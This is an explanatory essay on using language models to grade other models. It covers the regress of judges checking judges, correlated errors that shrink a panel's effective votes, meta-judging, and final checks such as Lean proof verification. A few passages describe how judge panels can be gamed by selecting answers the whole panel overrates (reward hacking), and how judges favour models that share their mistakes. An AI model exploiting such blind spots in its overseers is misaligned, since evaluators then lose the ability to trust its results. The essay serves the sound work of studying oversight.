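# Checking AI answers with AI: the infinite regress of model judges and the adversarial protocols meant to end it

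## Why a model that checks another model needs checking itself

Many developers and researchers now use one large language model (LLM) to grade the answers of another, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, because it costs far less than human grading. This causes little trouble when people could check the answers by hand and only want to save money, but it becomes a problem when nobody can check them by hand.

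Suppose a mathematician asks a model to settle an open question and gets back a 50-page proof. She cannot follow it in the time she has, perhaps not at all, so she gives it to a second model, which replies that the proof is correct. She now has two outputs she cannot check instead of one, although the second feels like progress because it is much shorter.

An answer key, or ground truth, is a trusted record of the correct answers, so grading with one only requires comparison. A judge is a model or person that gives a verdict on a whole answer, as the second model did. A meta-judge gives a verdict on the judge's verdict. A critic has a narrower job, since it is rewarded for finding a specific error. A good critic also supplies a witness, which is evidence of the error that someone can check without reading the whole answer. Suppose page 31 of the proof relies on a lemma that n² + n + 41 is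 prime for every whole number n. The critic only needs to write "n = 40". Anyone with a calculator can find that the result is 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the lemma is false. "The lemma on page 31 is false" is a localized claim, and the adjudicator is the person or model that rules only on that claim.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example of a 50-page proof. Certifying the whole proof may be infeasible, but checking whether one suspect step follows from the previous one is often manageable. The paper's adjudicator, which it calls a verifier, has a fixed budget of effort and can rule that a witness is upheld, rejected or unresolved. It must never uphold a bad witness. An upheld witness therefore means that the answer is wrong, but the lack of one means only that the answer survived the critics who examined it.

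### The regress argument

Who monitors the judges? Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, asks this and concludes that "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. With its premises written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A judge's verdict is evidence about an answer only for someone who knows, at least roughly, how often that judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.
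2. Learning those two rates takes a sample of answers with correct labels.
3. The labels come either from a source that people trust without a further check, such as an answer key, or from another judge.
4. For the answers at issue, no such trusted source exists.
5. So the labels come from another judge, and premise 1 applies to that judge too.

The same steps then apply to the new judge, and to the one after it. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is a claim about probability.

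### What a verdict is worth

Let θ be the share of answers that are right, s the rate at which the judge accepts right answers (its sensitivity) and α the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{s\,\theta}{s\,\theta+\alpha\,(1-\theta)}$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 630 right and 120 wrong, so an accepted answer is right 84% of the time, up from 70%. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, it accepts 630 right and 240 wrong, and the figure drops to 72%, barely an improvement. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/α, the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. This ratio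 is 2.25 for the strict judge and 1.125 for the lax one.

A verdict of "correct" looks the same from either judge. The strict judge accepts 75% of all answers and the lax one 87%, but a reader can use these rates to tell the judges apart only if she already knows that 70% of the answers are right, which is what the grading was supposed to find out. An acceptance rate of 87% could come from the lax judge grading a model that is right 70% of the time, or from the strict judge grading a model that is right 94% of the time. In the second case, 97% of accepted answers are right. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to work out how often the model is right, how often the judge accepts right answers, and how often it accepts wrong ones.

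It is common to report the share of answers a judge accepts as if it were the model's accuracy, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their example is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that.

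Real judges differ about as much as the two imaginary ones. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the model judges, and its last column is calculated from the other figures by the method above.

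| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed | Chance that a passed proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', so someone comparing only pass rates would have picked it as the best judge. But the rates were close partly because it rejected 12.3% of the sound proofs, which offset many of the flawed proofs it accepted.

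Headline accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another on multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro with 84% accuracy, but GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so accepting every answer would have been about 81% accurate. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions come with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones.

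### Learning the error rates

Those rates are known only because experts or an answer key supplied the labels. When a judge's rates are unknown, the direct remedy is to pay people to label some examples. In one case that Lee and colleagues work out, about 200 human-labelled examples narrow the estimate of a model's accuracy to an interval less than ten percentage points wide. This is affordable, but it may not be worth doing. Choi and colleagues compared the number of labels needed to calibrate a judge with the number needed to grade a random sample directly, without a judge. Calibration needed fewer labels in 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, even on the generous assumption that the judge's verdicts cost nothing.

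If people can label only the easier answers, a judge calibrated on those may have different error rates on the hard ones. Gonzalez and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 marked proofs in complex analysis 0.14 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and proofs in another field as much as 0.20 higher. If a judge's leniency varies that much between two university subjects, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same between an exam problem and an open one.

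Premise 2 has a partial exception. Two judges who disagree about whether an answer is right cannot both be correct, and counting their disagreements can sometimes prove more about their accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel examined 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, each graded "first is better", "second is better" or "tie" by GPT-4 and by a panel of people. He proved from the tallies alone, without an answer key, that at least one of the two graders must be less than 50% accurate on at least one of the three grades. The method cannot show which grader that is. It also proves nothing when judges agree closely, since they may be making the same mistakes.

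### Endless, circular or stopped

The regress is older than computing. Ancient sceptics challenged every claim to knowledge by asking for the reason behind each reason, an argument traditionally credited to one of them, Agrippa. In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert named it the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A chain of reasons can go on for ever, run in a circle, or stop at something people accept without a further reason. Each of these has a counterpart in how people evaluate models.

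Checking each judge with a stronger model has no natural end. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the automated verdicts differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, re-graded 40 of the disputed cases without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the judges in 45% of them. The paper takes this only as a sign that the disputes were not mostly clear-cut mistakes by the judges. That caution seems right, because checking GPT-5.5's grades would take yet another grader. In practice, the checking stops when the budget runs out, and the last verdict goes unchecked.

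Evaluating a model judge against its own verdicts is circular, because its measured false-positive rate will be zero whatever the true rate is. Labels from a different model with overlapping blind spots provide only a partial check. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that all LLM-as-judge schemes are circular by construction, because producing an answer and evaluating it are the same kind of operation, and that calibrating the evaluator cannot fix this. The criticism holds for uncalibrated judges but not for all judges. Error rates measured against an independent answer key add outside information, and a verdict from a judge with a known s/α of 2.25 does shift the odds.

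The chain of checks can instead stop at an answer key, a person, a program that runs tests or, in mathematics, a formal proof that software checks line by line. Stopping means deciding to trust one of these, and some are much better places to stop than others. Lee and colleagues stop at people and treat human judgement as the truth. So do Gonzalez and colleagues, who assigned two experts to each problem where they could and a third to settle disagreements. But people make mistakes too. Choi and colleagues point out that calibrating a judge against fallible labels measures its agreement with the labellers rather than its accuracy. If nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per answer cannot in general determine how accurate the model is.

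### When the regress does harm

Some regresses are harmless. If a sentence is true, then it is true that it is true, and so on without end, but the first sentence's truth doesn't depend on the second. A regress is a problem when each link depends entirely on the next. If each debtor in a line will pay only when the next one pays, there is no money however long the line is. In the same way, adding another judge with an unknown error rate to a chain of such judges gives us no grounds for trusting any of them.

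The chain of judges becomes harmless if there is a reason outside the chain to trust one of them. For example, someone may have measured a judge's error rates on a representative sample with good labels. A sceptic can still ask who checked the labels, but the judge's verdict provides some evidence.

The regress also becomes harmless if each step asks a smaller question than the one before, because the chain then reaches, after finitely many steps, a question that a person can settle by looking. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) offers some hope of this. It notes that evaluation gets simpler as a monitoring chain grows longer, since a judge comparing two complex answers has only three options: pick one, pick the other or call a tie. But fewer options do not always make a question easier. "Is this verdict on the 50-page proof correct?" has a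 yes-or-no answer, yet it is exactly as hard as "Is the 50-page proof correct?" A meta-judge that reviews whole verdicts therefore does not make the question smaller. It would need a narrower question, such as "Is 1681 prime?"

### The post-comprehension regime

While people could still check answers, the regress stayed mostly theoretical, since anyone who doubted a judge could buy more labels. Marro and colleagues describe the situation in which that remedy fails and name it the post-comprehension regime. In it, current ways of benchmarking no longer measure significant improvement in frontier models, and at least one of these conditions holds:

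- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
- Ground truth is unavailable: even when a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot practically verify it.
- People cannot feasibly evaluate whole answers.
- Difficulty labels stop meaning anything, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

Without verifiable reference answers or a way to review a whole answer, premise 4 of the regress argument holds, and the regress has none of its usual stopping points. Problems with the questions and difficulty labels also undermine premise 2's remedy, a calibration sample with correct labels. When a model fails a question that no person can solve, the question itself may be flawed.

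The regime arrives gradually, and at different times in different fields. Experts could still grade the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, though it took them more than 1,000 hours. Marro and colleagues note that mathematicians reportedly spent months writing a few hundred research-level problems for the benchmark FrontierMath. Tests also become outdated faster than they used to. Models needed roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, whereas the model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, almost as soon as they were released.

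On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. When a result has no certificate, a reader from outside the specialty is in the same position as the mathematician with her fifty pages. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list regress as one of three structural faults of automated proof-solving, and warn that reading so many manuscripts will take more human attention than is available. They call the release industrial pollution, while Leech and colleagues call it "insanely impressive",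 but readers are in short supply on either view. A specialist who asks a model which manuscripts deserve her time is again relying on a model's judgment.

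## What a second, third or ninth model judge adds

If a second model recommends the same manuscript, the specialist has more reason to trust the recommendation, unless the two models tend to wrongly recommend the same manuscripts. How much more depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how much those errors overlap. She can estimate both from a labelled sample before she pays for a larger panel.

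### Errors that two judges share

When two judges accept the same false claim, neither objects, so nothing prompts a person to look. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two judges accept, and let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. The share of false claims that both accept is then

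$$FA = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap due to chance, and the rest comes from the correlation.

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first judge accepts 100. If the judges' errors are independent, the second rejects 90 of those, so both accept 1% of all false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.3, the second rejects 63, and both accept 3.7% (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). If ρ = 1, they accept exactly the same false claims, so the second rejects none and the rate stays at 10%. If each judge also accepts 90% of true claims, acceptance by both multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 81 when errors are independent, but by only about 23 when errors on both true and false claims correlate at 0.3.

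A second judge can be useful even if it is much worse than the first. If it accepts 30% of false claims, but its errors correlate with the first judge's at only 0.05, then 3.7% of false claims draw no objection from either judge. Someone still has to settle the disagreements, since an objection doesn't show which judge is wrong.

### Nine judges, two votes

The usual argument for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. In many tasks, model judges are easily right more than half the time, but the independence condition is harder to meet.

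Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. For k judges whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation of φ,

$$\text{effective votes}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation φ, the average error of k judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average error of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges would have the same variance, so that is the number of effective votes. As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ. With φ = 0.3, even a thousand judges provide fewer than 3.4 effective votes.

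*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

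The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same patterns of error on easier and harder items, and their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

Even unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. If judges this accurate erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of items when at least one judge dissented.

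The deficit was similar on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two model answers.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
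|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair, because nobody can identify the best member without labels. The average judge in the main test was right on 67.5% of items, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random, which is a real benefit for someone with no labels. But anyone with the labels needed to measure how correlated the judges are can also identify the best one, and on three of the four datasets that judge alone would have done clearly better than the panel.

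Kohli tried several ways to improve the nine-judge panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy gave 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, gave 70.7%, probably because it counts agreement on shared errors as evidence of reliability. Six of the nine possible removals of a single judge made the panel more accurate. Five judges supplied the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes on average, and the last four together added about a fifth of a vote.

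These figures count any departure from the human majority as an error, so doubtful labels push up the measured correlation between the judges' errors. A third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most. If 45 people call a pair neutral and 40 say that the first sentence implies the second, nine judges that side with the 40 have not clearly made a mistake, but their answers are still counted as nine shared errors. A judge that read the sentences better than the crowd would also be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with the majority.

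They don't explain most of it, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on annotators' votes, produced the lowest figure of all. The type of task is a larger uncertainty. All four datasets ask for a choice between two or three options. Kohli notes that judges' errors may correlate differently on open-ended work, so anyone assembling a panel to grade long proofs would have to measure φ on that task.

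### Do errors converge as models improve?

Kohli's judges are no longer the best available, but the evidence mostly suggests that newer models do not fail in more varied ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

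Random choice is a low baseline, because question-writers make some wrong options tempting. Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether hard questions might be producing the pattern. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Mistakes were more alike in the stronger bands, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

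Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B, judging written answers without an answer key, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges tested showed the preference, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged model. Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the favouritism.

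More recent models show the same overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash with "decision models", cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Despite the difference in design, when one of the classifiers, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, against 50.3% if the errors had been independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated those errors too. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. The labels here are again human ratings, and the raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models.

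Two strong judges can miss fewer false claims than two weak ones even when their errors are more correlated. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, then 8.8% of false claims get past both. If better models halve that error rate while ρ rises to 0.5, only 5.5% do. But the second judge then catches 45% of the first one's errors, down from 56%.

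### Choosing a judge from another family

A common precaution is to pick the second judge from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families and five datasets of true and false claims. Their main results come from linear probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim true or false from a model's internal activations rather than its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

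The rise is partly due to the sample, in which two families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the false agreement rate in the second probe is 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Either way, changing family helps little, because the chance overlap term in the formula, p₁p₂, accounts for about half of false agreement, and a change of family reduces it only if the new judge is also more accurate. The modest drop in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point, whereas the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

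Kohli's panel doesn't support choosing judges by brand either. Its three most correlated pairs were all of judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, using probes to read activations instead of relying on text verdicts lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% when both methods called the same share of claims true. This was because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts.

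Measuring candidate judges is safer than inferring their independence from their origins. The test needs items like those the judges will face, labels from a trusted source, and a record of each candidate's errors. These are enough to calculate p₁, p₂, ρ and the share of the first judge's errors that the second would catch. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items, and he advises caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of judges. Accurate judges need larger samples because they make fewer errors. A judge that accepts 10% of false claims makes only about 20 such errors on 200 false claims, so an estimate of the share a second judge would catch could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

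### What can be learned without labels

Contradictions reveal some errors even without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two opposite claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, which we can tell without comparing the numbers. If two judges both accept both claims, they make the same error. The proportion of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement cannot be lower.

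Suppose two judges see 100 pairs like this and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, they also accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four, they accept the false claim ("larger") and reject the true one ("smaller"). Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and without labels it looks the same as a correct verdict.

A cleverer analysis of the verdicts cannot find the flips, because the record would look the same if 61 really were the larger number and the verdicts were correct. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower limit derivable from unlabelled verdicts without assumptions about which claims are true. The only upper limit is the rate at which both judges accept the same claim. That rate was usually above 70% for text verdicts, while the typical false-agreement rate on each dataset was between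 2% and 33%.

How much the floor catches depends on how the judges fail. With text verdicts, corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it caught 5% to 77%. Training a judge to stop contradicting itself can turn its remaining errors into flips, so a floor near zero may mean that two judges share few errors or that they share many but make them consistently. The method also fails on a faulty pair in which both claims are true.

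In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a matching limit for judges that give scores. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Suppose every judge scores confident-sounding answers one point too high. The scores would be the same if those answers were one point better and the judges had not made this error, so no one can tell from the scores alone which is the case.

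They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is the judge's own, and assume these are independent:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the term with u, and c doesn't affect how much the judges disagree. A large panel can therefore agree closely and still be badly wrong. The risk grows when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one the panel scores highest, because this selection favours answers that the whole panel overrates.

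Detecting errors shared by the whole panel takes outside information or an assumption about the errors. Comparing the panel with one stronger judge isn't enough, because that judge's mistakes look the same as mistakes the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures would be enough if their errors were independent of each other and of the panel's. They consider this independence most credible when the two measures work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a model judge kept out of the panel.

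### Judges of judges

Meta-judging puts the regress into practice. Besides the question and the answer, a meta-judge usually gets the first judge's verdict and reasons, which a second judge would not. If those reasons include a clear error, such as a claim that 1681 is prime, the meta-judge can catch it without redoing the rest of the work.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), describes the published results as encouraging. Yuran Li and colleagues had several models score judgments against a rubric and discarded those that scored below a threshold. The survey reports that this raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a benchmark for model judges. A filter like this is useful if people can handle the rejected cases, but less so if every answer needs a grade. Li and colleagues also tested only 350 judgments.

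In Meta-Rewarding, a method from Tianhao Wu and colleagues, one small Llama model writes answers, judges them, judges its own judgments, and trains on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. That benchmark also uses a model judge, so much of the evidence for the meta-judge comes from another judge, although Silva and colleagues report better agreement with human evaluators too. The gains had stalled by the third round, and the order in which the model saw judgments still affected which ones it favoured.

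A meta-judge can also overturn correct verdicts. If a judge gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts right, a meta-judge that overturns 40% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones corrects 80 and reverses 80 that were correct, so accuracy stays at 80%. Whether another layer helps depends on both rates, which nobody can measure without labels.

Silva and colleagues concede most of this. They conclude that stacking models to judge one another has limited value because the models share similar biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". They consider human judgment essential, especially for subtle tasks and those that involve values. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn of "meta-evaluation drift" in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. This happens when a stack of model judges becomes more consistent with itself while moving away from human judgment. For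 example, a shared preference for fluent answers over accurate ones could grow stronger with each layer. They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

### How many true labels a judge can save

Evaluators need some true labels, but a model judge can reduce how many. In a standard method, the judge grades every answer and people grade a random subset. Comparing their grades on the subset shows how much the judge overrates or underrates the model on average, and the evaluator subtracts that difference from the judge's average grade. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge only slightly reduces the number of labels needed.

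*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives an upper limit on how many true labels any unbiased method of this kind can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²). The main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model's answers are. In that case r² cannot exceed ½, so even with unlimited verdicts the evaluator needs at least half as many true labels as she would without a judge.

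For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, so half its rejections are false alarms. In that case r² is 0.44, and about 560 true labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 true labels alone. At worst, the judge accepts every answer, including the 100 wrong ones. Its verdicts are still 90% accurate, but they don't reduce the number of true labels needed.

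In practice, model judges usually reduced the number of labels needed by less than the theorem allows. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the judges cut that number by more than half only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Choi and colleagues similarly found that calibrating a judge rarely took fewer labels than grading a random sample directly.

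A judge's uncorrected verdicts can reverse a ranking of models, which is worse than saving nothing. Suppose several models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions where it is wrong. Every extra correct answer then contradicts the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some errors corrected. Kim and colleagues found a milder effect among real models, with judges overstating the accuracy of weaker models and understating that of stronger ones.

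The theorem assumes that the evaluator picks the labelled examples uniformly at random, though Dorner and colleagues rarely gained much from more careful sampling. It also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing in advance about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds limits on the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate, which can reduce the number of labels needed if there are good grounds for those limits.

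The most important exception is a judge that is much better at judging than the model is at answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the most a label can be worth under the standard method rises from two to 20. A judge with no greater general ability can be that much more accurate only where checking an answer is far easier than producing it. For example, a calculator can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them.

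## What the checking can finally rest on

A chain of verification stops at a final check, whose result people generally trust without checking it again. One example is using a calculator to confirm that two factors multiply to the right number. This check is both sound, meaning it rarely accepts something false, and complete, meaning it usually accepts something true.

Most answers don't come with a check that good. An evaluator can usually choose from the five in the table, and it makes sense to consider them in the order listed. The first three can settle an answer without anyone's opinion, while the last two always need a person's judgment. Localized claims come last because a ruling on a single claim can only show that the answer is wrong, whereas a person who can judge the whole answer can find that it is right.

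| Final check | What people must still trust | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The author of the key | Writing the key | Questions nobody can answer; right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| Running the code or a test | That the test matches the requirement | Writing the test | Inputs nobody tried |
| Machine-checked proof | The checking software and the formal statement | Putting the problem and the proof into a formal language | Questions with no formal statement |
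| A person judging the whole answer | That person's competence and attention | Expert time, which grows with the answer's length | Long answers, and answers beyond the expert |
| A person judging one localized claim | That person's ruling and the critics' search | Running the critics, plus a short ruling for each claim | Errors that critics miss or that no single part reveals |

### Keys, tests and a checker that is never fooled

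An answer key makes grading easy but shifts the work to whoever writes the key. Some keys take little work because the author starts from the answer. For example, she can multiply two large primes and ask the model for the factors. Marro and colleagues point out that such procedural generation works only in fields with formal specifications and extends poorly to open-ended reasoning. A key also usually covers only the final answer. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right, and one that saw the key in training may get all of them right.

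Without an answer key, a computer can sometimes test the answer directly. Suppose a model writes a program to sort lists, and the evaluator tests whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The evaluator can also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but the test still covers only the inputs she tries. Such testing is complete, because a correct program passes every correct test, but it isn't sound, because some faulty programs pass too. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, provided the expected output is right.

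For some problems, a short conventional program can quickly and fully check any proposed solution. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used such problems to compare GPT-4's checks of its own work with those of an outside program. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. In graph colouring, no two connected points of a network may share a colour, which a program can check by looking at every connection. The planning tasks asked for a series of moves to rearrange blocks.

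GPT-4 checked and revised its own proposals for up to 15 rounds. Its results got worse in almost every task because it often rejected correct solutions. When the outside programs did the checking, results improved substantially in all the tasks. Stechly and colleagues then dropped the feedback and repeated the original question until the outside program accepted a solution. That kept most or all of the improvement, so the gain came mainly from the checker's soundness rather than its feedback.

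Some arithmetic shows why soundness matters. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 20% of its tries, and each try is independent. With a perfect checker and 15 tries, it ends up with a correct solution 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 96% of the time. With a judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, the first accepted solution is right only 0.18/(0.18 + 0.32) = 36% of the time, and more tries don't raise that figure. The 96% is optimistic, since a model that misreads a puzzle once will probably misread it again, but there is still a real gap between the two checkers.

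GPT-4's error rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. Stechly and colleagues suspected that checking might be no easier than solving for a system that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, but what models did in 2026 is hard to explain that way. The combination of a fallible model and a sound checker is still in use, though. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a project in which dozens of Claude agents wrote proofs and the proof language Lean accepted or rejected them. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review the problem statements and software checks the solutions. Even self-checking now relies partly on an outside program, since Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its own hypotheses when working on new results.

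### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Every mathematical statement is a type, a precise description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object, or term, of that type. According to lecture notes from MIT, the kernel checks that a given term has the claimed type.

For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To conclude Q, a proof must give this function a proof of P, and the kernel checks that the input proves exactly P. The kernel can also do calculations. To confirm that 40² + 40 + 41 = 41 × 41, it computes both sides and gets 1681 for each. A proof with millions of lines is made up of steps like these.

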